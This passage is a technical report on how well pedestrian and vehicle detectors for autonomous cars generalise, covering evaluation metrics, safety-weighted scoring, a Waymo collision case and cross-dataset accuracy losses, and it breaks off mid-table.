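# Generalisation in pedestrian and vehicle detection for autonomous vehicles

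## How a driving detector works and what generalisation means

Pedestrian and vehicle detection is the part of automated driving that finds other road users in sensor data. The model that does this, called a detector, takes in a camera image or other sensor reading and returns boxes around objects, each with a class such as "pedestrian" or "car" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Developers train detectors on images in which people have marked the correct boxes. No training set contains every street, kind of weather and type of road user, so a vehicle in service keeps meeting conditions that its training data lacked. Generalisation is how well a detector performs on data outside its training set. In this report, the term mostly refers to performance in a new domain, where a domain is a set of conditions such as one city, one camera or night-time rain.

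### From image to braking decision

Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022) built a deliberately generic pedestrian detector in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, and its standard parts illustrate the whole process. The detector takes a street image of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels. Its backbone, a network pretrained on a large collection of everyday photographs, turns the pixels into a coarse grid of features, in which each cell holds a list of numbers summarising the patch of image around it. Further layers refine the grid, and in some versions they combine several resolutions because a nearby pedestrian may fill hundreds of pixels and a distant one a few dozen.

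Three small output networks, called heads, then take the grid as input. The first scores how likely each cell is to contain the centre of a pedestrian. The second estimates the pedestrian's height in pixels, and the third corrects the position, because each cell covers more than one pixel. Together they produce a large set of candidate boxes with scores. A detector for several classes gives each candidate a score for each class. Some detectors work in two stages instead, first proposing regions that might contain an object, then classifying each region and adjusting its box.

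Neighbouring cells usually produce boxes for the same person, so the raw output is full of near-copies. Removing them takes a measure of overlap, and the standard one is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(b,g)=\frac{\mathrm{area}(b\cap g)}{\mathrm{area}(b\cup g)}$$

Two boxes of equal height, each 40 pixels wide, have an IoU of 30/50 = 0.6 if one is 10 pixels to the side of the other. At 15 pixels, the IoU is 25/55, or about 0.45. Non-maximum suppression, the usual method for deleting duplicates, keeps the highest-scoring box, discards every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a limit (0.5 in this detector), and repeats the step with the next-highest remaining box. In a crowd, when one person stands partly in front of another, it may delete the correct box for the person behind as a duplicate.

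The last step is to apply a confidence threshold, the score below which the system discards boxes. Feifel and colleagues set it at 0.01, which keeps nearly every box and suits a benchmark that varies the threshold afterwards. A car that braked for every box above 0.01 would brake almost constantly. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more people.

The surviving boxes go to a tracker, which links them from frame to frame and estimates each object's position and velocity. The planner then decides whether to brake or steer. Tracking can repair some errors, such as when the detector misses a pedestrian in a single frame, but it can't recover a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every frame. Misses tend to occur in consecutive frames because their causes, such as a dark coat or bad light, persist from one frame to the next.

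A camera image does not measure distance directly. Lidar measures it by timing laser pulses, and returns a cloud of three-dimensional points even in the dark. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and closing speed, and works better in fog and rain, but its picture is coarse. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes a race car whose sensors include seven cameras, three lidars and four radars. Each sensor type has its own detection method, and a fusion module matches the resulting detections before they reach the tracker. This arrangement is known as late fusion. If one sensor fails, the others still deliver detections, but the module can pair the wrong detections when those from different sensors are inconsistent.

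### Counting errors

To score a detector, evaluators compare its boxes with the labelled ones. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a fairness analysis of pedestrian detectors, sets out the usual procedure. It goes through the boxes from the highest score to the lowest. A box that overlaps a labelled pedestrian with an IoU of at least 0.5 is a true positive (TP), provided no earlier box has already matched that pedestrian. Any other box is a false positive (FP). A labelled pedestrian left without a match is a false negative (FN), or miss. From these counts come three ratios:

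$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad \text{miss rate}=\frac{FN}{TP+FN}=1-\text{recall}$$

In an invented scene with five labelled pedestrians, the detector returns six boxes. Four match pedestrians, with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40. Another surrounds a figure on a poster (0.70), and the last surrounds a tree trunk (0.20). The fifth pedestrian, half hidden by a van, gets no box.

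| Confidence threshold | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 adds a correct detection of a person. Lowering it further to 0.1 adds only a false detection of the tree. The detector misses the pedestrian behind the van at every threshold.

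Since every ratio depends on the threshold, benchmarks summarise performance over many thresholds at once. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision *p* against recall *r*, and mean average precision (mAP) is its average over the *K* object classes:

$$AP_k=\int_0^1 p_k(r)\,dr\qquad mAP=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}AP_k$$

In the invented scene, AP is 0.2 × (1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.8) = 0.72, using the common convention that takes the highest precision at each recall level or above. The last fifth of the recall axis adds nothing because the detector never finds the fifth person. A higher AP is better. In mAP50, a match requires an IoU of at least 0.5.

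Pedestrian benchmarks more often use the log-average miss rate (LAMR), for which lower is better. Evaluators choose nine levels of false positives per image, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1. For each level they find the confidence threshold *c* that comes closest without exceeding it, read off the miss rate MR, and take the geometric mean:

$$LAMR=\exp\left(\frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9}\ln MR(c_i)\right)$$

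The top of that range, one false positive per image, is very permissive for a car, because a camera running at ten frames a second would produce ten false boxes every second. Researchers also usually report LAMR on a "reasonable" subset of pedestrians. In CityPersons, a widely used set of labelled street images, this subset consists of people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible.

### What training minimises, and what a vehicle needs

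Training adjusts a detector's parameters *W* to reduce a loss *L*, a number that grows as scores and boxes depart from the labels. Write *x* for an image, *y* for its correct labels, and *f* for the detector. *GIFT* (2026), which presents a method for training detectors on a single domain, gives the objective as the smallest expected loss over a source distribution, *P_s*, from which the training data comes:

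$$W_s=\arg\min_W\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_s}\left[L(f_W(x),y)\right]$$

The vehicle, however, drives in a target distribution, *P_t*, and what counts there is the target risk:

$$R_t(W_s)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_t}\left[L(f_{W_s}(x),y)\right]$$

The source risk, *R_s*, is the same expression with *P_s* in place of *P_t*. Any difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift. The training objective does not include *P_t*.

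Developers normally hold out part of a dataset, train on the rest, and report the score on the held-out part. This guards against a detector that has only memorised its training images. But the held-out images also come from *P_s*, so their average loss estimates *R_s*. Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians by day and 25% at night, and 2% of the pedestrians in its dataset appear in night images. The held-out miss rate will be about 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 25% = 5.4%. For a taxi service with 30% of its pedestrian encounters at night, the same detector's miss rate would be 11%. Collecting ten times as many held-out images from the same source would make the 5.4% estimate more precise but would not move it closer to 11%.

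If developers know the miss rate in each condition, they can reweight those rates for the intended service, as in the sum above. This works only for conditions that appear in the data, so developers can't do it for night rain if the dataset contains none.

A held-out score can be too optimistic even as an estimate of source risk. When developers split a video's frames at random, nearly identical frames, a fraction of a second apart, end up in both the training and held-out sets. Choosing a model on the same images used to report its results adds a milder bias. Feifel and colleagues, for example, kept the version from each training run with the lowest LAMR on the CityPersons validation images, then reported results on those images. This common practice makes the chosen version look slightly better than it would on fresh images from the same cities.

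### Four ways the road can differ from the data

**Appearance.** The same kind of object produces different pixels in different light and weather. At night, headlights may show only a pedestrian's legs, and rain blurs a car's edges and makes the road reflect its lights. The Diverse Weather Dataset, one of the benchmarks in *GIFT*, isolates this shift by pairing clear daytime images with images of fog, rain at dusk, rain at night and clear nights.

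**Object frequency** can differ between the training city and a new one even when each object looks the same. For example, a detector might be trained in a city with few electric scooters and used in a city with many. In this example, a scooter rider is nine times as likely as a pedestrian to produce the pixels of a certain distant figure. If pedestrians outnumber riders 100 to 1 in the training city, the correct probability of "scooter rider" there is 9/109, about 8%. If they outnumber riders only 3 to 1 in the new city, the correct probability for the same pixels is 9/12, or 75%. A detector whose scores reflect the training city will tend to report a pedestrian, and the tracker will then predict walking pace for something moving at 20 km/h.

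**Sensor.** Moving a detector from a saloon car to a delivery van changes the geometry of every image, even if the street and weather stay the same. On a flat road, with a level camera 1.5 metres up and a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall and 20 metres away measures 170 pixels, and their feet appear 150 pixels below the horizon. If the camera is 2.5 metres up, feet at that same position in the image belong to a person 33 metres away, who measures only 102 pixels if they are the same height. Any link between position and size that the detector learned in training is therefore wrong on the van.

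A detector can only return classes that its developers listed. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, includes wheelchair users, debris and lost cargo among the things a driving system may have to detect. A detector with classes for only pedestrians, cars and bicycles has no correct output for a mattress on the motorway. Training can even lead it to treat mattresses as background, because any in the training images were unlabelled. The test score doesn't count these misses, because mattresses are unlabelled in the test set too.

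These shifts often occur together. A van entering service in a new city in November may encounter all four in its first week. How much each shift reduces accuracy has to be measured.

Researchers respond with either domain generalisation or domain adaptation. In domain generalisation, they train the detector on source domains and use no data from the target. *GIFT* follows a strict form of this rule, with a single source domain. In domain adaptation, they also adjust the detector with target data, usually without labels, because recording a city takes much less work than drawing boxes on the recordings. Adaptation suits a planned launch in a known place, but is little help with a dust storm that nobody has recorded. Developers can also use target data by accident in work they call domain generalisation, for example by comparing ten training runs on images from the target city and keeping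 the best one.

### Stating the target first

So far *P_t* has covered whatever a vehicle meets on the road. Engineers define it more precisely with an operational design domain (ODD), the operating conditions for which they design a driving system. The EU regulation's definition covers limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) groups an ODD's contents into stationary elements such as road type, transient ones such as weather and light, and moving ones such as pedestrians. The international standard for specifying an ODD, *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503), applies mainly to systems that drive themselves under limited conditions. At level 5, the top of the industry's automation scale, a system's ODD has no limits.

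Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer sets the boundaries of the operational design domain (ODD), and the system must recognise them while driving. The conditions to monitor include rain, snow, fog, light intensity and road category. When the vehicle reaches a boundary, it must bring itself to a safe stop. According to Sidley's summary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), draft United Nations rules also require manufacturers to describe the ODD by geography, roads, weather, lighting and other road users.

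Developers who make generalisation a design goal first state the target conditions and derive what the detector must do in them, and only then choose data, training methods and tests. Research teams usually do the reverse, training a detector on the dataset they have and then looking for places where it still works.

Speed shows how a line in an ODD becomes a requirement on a detector. Feifel and colleagues estimate the distance at which an emergency braking system must react as

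$$d=d_s+d_v+\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}+v\,t$$

with a 2-metre margin *d_s*, 4 metres from rear axle to front *d_v*, a low friction coefficient *μ* of 0.3, gravitational acceleration *g*, and a processing time *t* of 0.4 seconds. At 30 km/h this comes to 22 metres, where a pedestrian measures about 190 pixels in their images. Put 50 km/h into the same formula and the distance is about 45 metres, which shrinks the pedestrian to roughly 90 pixels. An ODD of city streets at 50 km/h, including rain at night, therefore calls for reliable detection of 90-pixel pedestrians in night rain. Developers then need such pedestrians in the training data, and others in the test data.

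No list of requirements will cover every combination of driving conditions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can enumerate all driving situations, and calls for test cases that cover all the essential scenarios in the original design. Ünal and colleagues compiled 232 ODD concepts, from road markings to weather, excluding moving road users. These alone form 26,796 pairs. Some pairs are impossible and many are harmless, but a detector will still meet combinations inside its ODD that its developers never recorded. An ODD narrows the range of conditions a detector must handle and makes that range easier to describe, but the detector still has to generalise.

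Developers can also narrow the operating conditions when the evidence falls short. Under guidance from the University of York, they define these conditions, demonstrate safe operation within them, and consider further restrictions if they cannot. For the taxi service above, that could mean keeping the cars off the road on rainy nights until the detector passes its tests in rain at night.

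## Why a high benchmark score does not show that a detector is safe

Keeping a self-driving taxi off wet roads at night until its detector passes a test protects people only if the test counts the errors that would hurt them. The standard pedestrian benchmark does this badly. It counts missing a distant person on the pavement the same as missing someone in front of the bumper, and it leaves out some of the people nearest the car. These problems arise even when the test images come from the detector's own dataset, so they are separate from any accuracy it loses in a new city.

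### Whom the "reasonable" subset leaves out

Researchers usually report log-average miss rate (LAMR) on the "reasonable" subset of CityPersons, which leaves out anyone under 50 pixels tall or less than 65% visible. Visibility is the area of a box around the visible part of a person, divided by the area of a box around the whole person. Whether a detector finds or misses the omitted people does not affect its score.

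The 50-pixel height limit does little harm at city speeds, but the margin is small for children. In the camera geometry that Feifel and colleagues use, an adult 1.7 metres tall appears 50 pixels tall at about 84 metres. A child one metre tall appears that size at 49 metres, only 4 metres beyond the 45 metres within which a car at 50 km/h must react on a slippery road.

The visibility limit is worse because it applies at any distance. An adult ten metres ahead who is about to step out between two parked cars is more than 400 pixels tall in the image. But if a bonnet covers the lower 40% of their body, they are only 60% visible, so the subset excludes them. Feifel and colleagues show real cases from CityPersons, including one in which a group is crossing right in front of the car and the subset omits the person directly ahead.

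Detectors do much worse on the omitted people, and their scores differ much more. Feifel and colleagues collected published results for F2DNet, BGCNet and APD, three pedestrian detectors from 2020 to 2022. Their LAMRs are 8.7%, 8.8% and 8.8% on the reasonable subset, but 32.6%, 43.9% and 46.6% on people less than 65% visible. Some of those people are so well hidden that no camera could detect them. That is a good reason to report them separately, but it doesn't justify treating a headline figure that leaves them out as a measure of safety.

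### Re-scoring 44 detectors

To separate the errors that the benchmark mixed together, Feifel and colleagues used a second set of labels for the same images, which assign every pixel to an object. From these they calculated how much of each box the person filled. If the person filled less than 60%, they checked what occupied the rest and classified the person as occluded by the environment (cars, signs, plants or the edge of the image), by a crowd, or by an ambiguous mixture. They classified clearly visible people as foreground if they were at least 190 pixels tall and as background otherwise. The validation images contain 348 foreground and 1,269 background pedestrians, plus 932 in the three occlusion categories.

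False positives also differ in how much trouble they cause. A box centred on a real person but of the wrong size is a scale error, and one that overlaps a person too loosely to count as a match is a localisation error. In both cases, a person is there. Feifel and colleagues call all other false positives ghost detections, and these can make the car brake unnecessarily.

They then computed a filtered LAMR. It works like the ordinary one, except that the miss rate covers a single category *P*:

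$$MR_P(c)=\frac{|FN(c)\cap P|}{|P|}$$

A further version sets the nine confidence thresholds by fixed numbers of ghost detections per image instead of fixed numbers of all false positives. Feifel and colleagues trained 11 detectors on each of four backbones, changing only the random starting values between runs on the same backbone. The table gives mean scores in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Lower is better for every score.

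| Backbone | LAMR, reasonable subset | Filtered, background | Filtered, foreground | Foreground at fixed ghost detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1 (9.0–9.2) | 9.0 (8.7–9.4) | 3.8 (3.2–4.4) | 1.6 (1.2–2.0) |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5 (10.1–10.8) | 10.4 (10.0–10.8) | 4.7 (4.2–5.2) | 2.8 (2.5–3.1) |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0 (10.7–11.3) | 11.2 (10.8–11.6) | 5.2 (4.8–5.5) | 2.2 (1.9–2.4) |
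| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6 (11.2–12.1) | 12.4 (11.7–13.1) | 4.5 (4.2–4.9) | 1.9 (1.2–2.5) |

The background scores put the backbones in the same order as the benchmark, as expected when background pedestrians outnumber foreground ones by nearly four to one. The foreground order is different. BGC-HRNet-w32 has the best mean in every column, but FPN-ResNet-50 rises from last to second, and at fixed ghost detections its interval overlaps that of BGC-HRNet-w32. MDLA-UP-34 falls from second to last. A team choosing between MDLA-UP-34 and FPN-ResNet-50 by benchmark score would pick MDLA-UP-34, whose foreground score is about 50% worse.

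A car's detector also has to run at one threshold, whereas every column in the table averages over nine. Feifel and colleagues therefore looked for the highest threshold at which each detector misses the fewest foreground pedestrians. Seven of the 44 detectors still miss one of the 348 foreground pedestrians (0.29%) at 0.01, the lowest threshold they tried. The other 37 find all 348, but that result is still compatible with a true miss rate close to 1 in 100.

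Setting a detector to find everybody also produces false alarms. The lowest rate for any detector at this operating point was 0.48 ghost detections (pedestrians who were not there) per image, or almost five a second at ten frames a second. A tracker would remove some of them. Neither LAMR nor its filtered version predicted how many ghost detections a detector would produce at this operating point. The threshold needed to find everybody also varied widely between training runs of the same design, so developers have to set it again for each detector they train.

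These detectors are several years old, and their scores are only of historical interest. The benchmark and foreground rankings differ because of which people the benchmark counts, so a newer detector with a better LAMR does not remove the difference.

### How speed moves the foreground

The 190-pixel boundary comes from the braking formula in the previous section and holds for a car at 30 km/h. Feifel and colleagues round the braking and processing terms up to whole metres. The first row below is their case. The other two rows apply the formula at 50 km/h, one on their slippery surface and one on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7.

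| Speed and friction | Fixed margins | Braking | Processing | Total | Height of a 1.7 m adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h, 0.3 | 2 + 4 m | 12 m | 4 m | 22 m | 190 pixels |
| 50 km/h, 0.3 | 2 + 4 m | 33 m | 6 m | 45 m | 93 pixels |
| 50 km/h, 0.7 | 2 + 4 m | 15 m | 6 m | 27 m | 155 pixels |

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the slippery-road total doubles when speed rises by only two-thirds. A pedestrian at that distance is half as tall in the image and covers about a quarter as many pixels. At 93 pixels tall, they also fall on the background side of the boundary, where the best backbone has a filtered LAMR of 9.0%, compared with 3.8% in the foreground. The background category also includes much smaller people, so 9.0% is not the miss rate for 93-pixel people. Still, a good foreground score at 30 km/h is weak evidence about 50 km/h, even on a dry road. Developers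 who use this method need to redraw the boundary for the top speed and worst road surface in their ODD.

### Weighting each error by its consequence

Pixel height is a crude stand-in for danger. A large figure may be walking away from the road, and a small one may be a motorcycle closing fast. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, replace it with a weight based on motion. For each object they take three quantities: its present distance from the car *d*, the closest distance *r* at which the two will pass if both keep their current velocity, and the time *t* until that happens. Each quantity has a limit beyond which it no longer matters, and the three combine into one weight between 0 and 1:

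$$\kappa=1-(1-\kappa_d)(1-\kappa_r)(1-\kappa_t)\qquad \kappa_x=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{x^2}{x_{\max}^2}\right)$$

With limits of 30 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds, a car 15 metres away that will pass within 5 metres in 4 seconds has a weight of 0.996. One 28 metres away that will pass at 18 metres in 7 seconds has a weight of 0.46. Safety-weighted recall is roughly the total weight of the objects the detector found divided by the total weight of all labelled objects. A matching version of precision penalises a falsely detected car just ahead more than one far behind.

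Ceccarelli and Montecchi ran nine detectors on nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 short driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, and scored them on cars only. They tried 1,500 combinations of the three limits. When a detection had to lie within half a metre of the true position, the safety ranking differed from the average precision (AP) ranking in 567 combinations. When it could be up to 4 metres away, the rankings differed in 1,425. So the AP ranking is fragile, but the safety ranking also depends on numbers that the evaluator picks. An evaluator could look for limits that suit a favourite detector. Ceccarelli and Montecchi advise setting the limits from the intended use, but this protects against such a choice only if evaluators set them before seeing the scores.

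Their weights also assume constant velocity, which suits cars better than pedestrians, who can turn in a single step. Reachability analysis drops that assumption and uses every movement a road user could make to calculate the positions from which a collision is still possible. A car at 50 km/h on the slippery road above needs about 5.1 seconds to stop, including the 0.4 seconds of processing. Someone walking at 1.5 metres a second covers almost 8 metres in that time, so anyone that close to the road ahead counts as a possible threat, even if they are standing still. Topan and colleagues, whose work Ceccarelli and Montecchi review, define critical zones in which perception has to be accurate. Worst-case reasoning is less useful on a busy shopping street, because nearly everyone is inside the zone and the metric comes close to ordinary recall again.

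Lyssenko and colleagues, also covered in that review, more simply look for the longest distance within which a detector finds every pedestrian. An engineer can compare that distance directly with the 22 or 45 metres from the braking formula.

None of these weights depends on how badly a collision would injure someone. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) adds this with a metric that multiplies each object's criticality by the severity of hitting it. For vehicles, criticality is close to 1 when a collision is one second away, 0.5 at two and a half seconds and close to 0 at four. A pedestrian has full criticality anywhere within four seconds' walk of the car, or 5 to 6 metres. Severity comes from statistical models of real accidents. The metric combines the objects into a score between 0 and 1, giving the worst miss 16 times the normal weight and the second worst 4 times, so that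 many easy detections can't outweigh one dangerous miss. The final result also includes a separate score for lane detection.

In one example from Gamerdinger and colleagues, the detector misses a vehicle coming from the left at a junction. As the two cars approach each other, the object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames, while the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) stays between 0.76 and 0.93. Across 159 accident scenarios, F1 averaged 0.974 and the object score averaged 0.70, with a minimum of 0.02. The detections came from a statistical model of a lidar, so the results show how the metric behaves but not how any real detector performs.

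The severity scale in *EPSM* can also understate the danger of missing a pedestrian. By the paper's formula, with speed in km/h, a 40-year-old pedestrian hit at 30 km/h has a 34% chance of death or serious injury, but the metric treats any chance below 50% as no predicted harm to the person. If its mapping is linear in that range, the severity is 0.27, and a detector that misses this pedestrian, alone in the scene and right beside the car, gets an object score of 0.73. The scale for final scores labels that band "good, low risk of bodywork damage".

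### Scoring a detector through a planner

All the weights so far come from formulas that somebody wrote by hand. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, let a planner determine how much each error matters. They trained a neural network on 1.2 million vehicle paths from nuScenes to predict where a car will be over the next few seconds, given the map and the objects around it. To score a detector, they run this planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measure how far the two predictions diverge:

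$$PKL=\sum_{\Delta}D_{KL}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid\text{true objects})\;\|\;p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid\text{detected objects})\big)$$

Here *x* is the car's position, Δ runs over future time steps, and the divergence of *P* from *Q* is the sum of *P* ln(*P*/*Q*) over all positions. Suppose the planner gives a 90% probability of stopping when it receives a pedestrian's box and 10% when the detector misses the pedestrian. For that single choice, the divergence is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76. If missing a parked car leaves the plan unchanged, the divergence is zero. Philion and colleagues chose scenes where their metric and standard ones gave different results, and found that people agreed with theirs 79% of the time.

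Critics object that such a score measures the planner as much as the detector. If the planner ignored cyclists, failing to detect them would not affect the score. Philion and colleagues' version also assumes that other road users do not react during the prediction, and the position its planner rated most likely was wrong by 1.27 metres on average.

Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, found a case that supports this objection. In a scene at a junction, they deleted the car nearest to the autonomous vehicle from a detector's output. Safety-weighted recall fell from 0.998 to 0.720, as it should, but the planner-based divergence improved from 3.67 to 3.31 because the path planned without that car happened to lie closer to the ideal one. Over 894 scenes, the rank correlation between this divergence and a combined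 score from the criticality weights was only 0.32. It rose to 0.60 in scenes with at most four cars where they had deliberately deleted some detections. Two metrics meant to measure safety can therefore give conflicting results in most ordinary scenes.

We can settle which metric is right by comparing them with collisions, but not by comparing them only with each other. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 lidar detectors in the same simulated car, driving each along 36 routes in heavy traffic with everything else fixed. Across the 16 detectors, plain AP had a correlation of 0.90 with the number of collisions. Weighting AP so that nearer objects count more raised this to 0.955. The planner-based measure, which is the average displacement between the paths planned from true and from detected objects, had a correlation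 of only 0.77.

That supports the objection to planner-based scores, and the simple distance weighting that did best needs no planner. The result also counts against dismissing benchmarks altogether, because AP ranked these detectors well. But the experiment used one planner and one simulator, and the detectors were trained in the same simulator that tested them, so it did not test anything like a move to a new city. The 16 detectors were also only eight designs, each saved at two stages of training. More important for safety, a correlation does not depend on the overall level of collisions, so it would still be 0.90 if every detector had crashed ten times as often. AP can help a team choose the better of two detectors, but it does not show that either is safe enough for public roads.

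### When detection works and the car still hits someone

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that the child had run into the road from behind a tall SUV. The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (27 to 10 km/h) before contact, and the child had minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's statement that its system detected the child as soon as they began to emerge. If that account is right, the car hit the child even though the detector worked as well as it could have.

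If the dry road had a friction coefficient of 0.7, the car took about 3.7 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph and needed another half a metre to stop. With the 0.4 seconds of processing time from the braking formula, a car approaching at 15 mph would have stopped short of the child. The friction coefficient and processing time are assumptions, but the result shows how much a small difference in approach speed can matter.

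Waymo says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. With equal braking, that corresponds to a driver who reacts about 0.3 seconds later than the car did. The comparison starts both at the same speed, so it leaves out a driver who had already slowed down because there were children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars outside a school.

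The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation that covers this question. According to Blad, it will examine how the vehicle is meant to behave near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, whether it keeps to speed limits, and what it did after the impact. Two other federal inquiries into Waymo concern school buses. The National Transportation Safety Board opened one on the day of the collision. The other is NHTSA's recall query into 2,895 vehicles, which Claims Journal reported in *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

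No metric in this section would have shown the danger in advance, because while the SUV hid the child, there was nobody in view to label and so no miss to count. Once the child appeared, the detection was correct. In those last few metres, the planner has to protect people by slowing the car enough that it can stop before the nearest place where someone could step out. With 5 metres of clear road and the same friction and processing time as above, that speed is about 13 mph.

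## How much accuracy is lost in new places and weather

Slowing to 13 mph beside parked cars protects a child only if the detector finds the child as soon as they appear, and it may have to do so in a city or a snowfall that its training data did not contain. Researchers estimate how much accuracy is lost in new conditions by training a detector on one dataset and testing it on another. The estimate depends on which score they compare the result with. Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*, trained a general-purpose detector, Cascade R-CNN, on CityPersons and got a log-average miss rate (LAMR) of 11.2% on held-out images from the same dataset. The same detector had a lower miss rate, 8.8%, on Caltech, a set of street images from Los Angeles in which pedestrians are easier to find. A Cascade R-CNN trained on Caltech scores 6.2% there, so training on CityPersons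 instead raised the miss rate by 2.6 points.

### Pedestrian detectors on an unfamiliar dataset

Hasan and colleagues make this comparison in both directions for seven detectors. The table shows LAMR (lower is better) in per cent on the "reasonable" subset. The first four detectors have designs adapted to pedestrians, and the last three are general-purpose.

| Detector | Tested on Caltech, trained on Caltech | Tested on Caltech, trained on CityPersons | Tested on CityPersons, trained on CityPersons | Tested on CityPersons, trained on Caltech |
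|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGCNet | 4.1 | 10.2 | 8.8 | 41.4 |
| CSP | 5.0 | 12.1 | 11.0 | 43.7 |
| ALFNet | 6.1 | 17.8 | 12.0 | 47.3 |
| FRCNN, adapted | 8.7 | 21.1 | 15.4 | 46.9 |
| FRCNN, plain | 12.2 | 17.6 | 24.1 | 52.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 9.7 | 11.8 | 16.4 | 40.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 6.2 | 8.8 | 11.2 | 36.5 |

These detectors are now outdated, but the change in their ranking is still informative. BGCNet is the best of the seven on each dataset when trained on that dataset. When it is trained on CityPersons and tested on Caltech, its LAMR is 2.5 times as high as when it is trained on Caltech. Cascade R-CNN's is only 1.4 times as high, and it does better than BGCNet. The two share a backbone, so the difference must come from the rest of the design or from how each was trained.

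Hasan and colleagues attribute part of the loss to designs tuned to one benchmark. Engineers who adapt a detector to pedestrians choose its default box shapes, input image scaling and feature grid resolution, and they tend to keep whatever scores best. The two FRCNN rows compare the same network with and without such choices. When both versions train on Caltech, the adapted one does better on Caltech (8.7% against 12.2%). When both train on CityPersons, the adapted one does worse on Caltech (21.1% against 17.6%). Tuning doesn't always hurt transfer, though, since the adapted version trained on Caltech still beats the plain one on CityPersons.

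In the same study, CSP does badly on EuroCity Persons, a larger dataset from 31 European cities, whether it trains on that dataset or on CityPersons. It scores 19.6% after training on CityPersons and 19.4% after training on EuroCity Persons itself (lower is better), while Cascade R-CNN scores 17.4% and 6.9%. Since CSP loses almost nothing by moving between datasets, its poor score is probably not a failure to generalise.

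The likely cause is the shape of the labelled boxes. CityPersons and Caltech use the same width-to-height ratio for every pedestrian box, and CSP has that ratio built in. EuroCity Persons does not fix the ratio, so a CSP box around the right person can overlap the label too little to count as a match. The version of CSP trained on EuroCity Persons does well on CityPersons (11.5%), which suggests it learned to detect people well.

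The table gives clearer evidence for the other part of the diagnosis, which concerns the training data. Every detector trained on Caltech has a LAMR between 36.5% and 52.4% on CityPersons. Caltech has 42,782 images, 14 times as many as the CityPersons training set, but they come from ten hours of driving in one city and show only 1,273 different people, each appearing about 11 times on average. CityPersons covers 27 cities in all, and its training images alone show 19,238 people, each of them once. Since the two sets have roughly similar numbers of labelled boxes (13,674 and 19,238), a lack of variety explains the result better than a lack of labels. The datasets also differ in country and camera, so the experiment doesn't show that the people in them account for the whole loss.

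On CityPersons, the choice of training data affected accuracy more than the choice of detector. Training on CityPersons instead of Caltech improved every detector by at least 24 points, whereas the best and worst detectors trained on Caltech were only 16 points apart. Moving to a new dataset doesn't always reduce accuracy. Cascade R-CNN trained on EuroCity Persons scored 10.9% on CityPersons, slightly better than the 11.2% it scored when trained on CityPersons itself.

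Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Pedestrian Detection*, found that a stronger backbone improved results within a dataset but not across datasets. They put Swin Transformer, then a leading backbone, into Cascade R-CNN. With training and testing both on CityPersons, it improved the score from 11.2% to 9.2% (lower is better). With training on CityPersons and testing on Caltech, it was no better than the older backbone (9.1% against 8.8%), and with training on Caltech and testing on CityPersons, it was worse (41.9% against 36.5%).

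### Why German cars made poor training data for America

A lidar detector has to predict a box's length, width, height and heading, so it can be wrong in more ways in a new country. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) converted five lidar datasets to a common format and trained a detector called PointRCNN on each. KITTI was recorded around Karlsruhe in Germany, Argoverse in Miami and Pittsburgh, and Lyft around Palo Alto in California. nuScenes was recorded in Boston and Singapore, and Waymo in Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. The table gives average precision (AP) in per cent (higher is better) for cars in plain view within 30 metres.

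| Trained on | Tested on KITTI | Argoverse | nuScenes | Lyft | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 82.5 | 27.7 | 13.3 | 51.8 | 11.9 |
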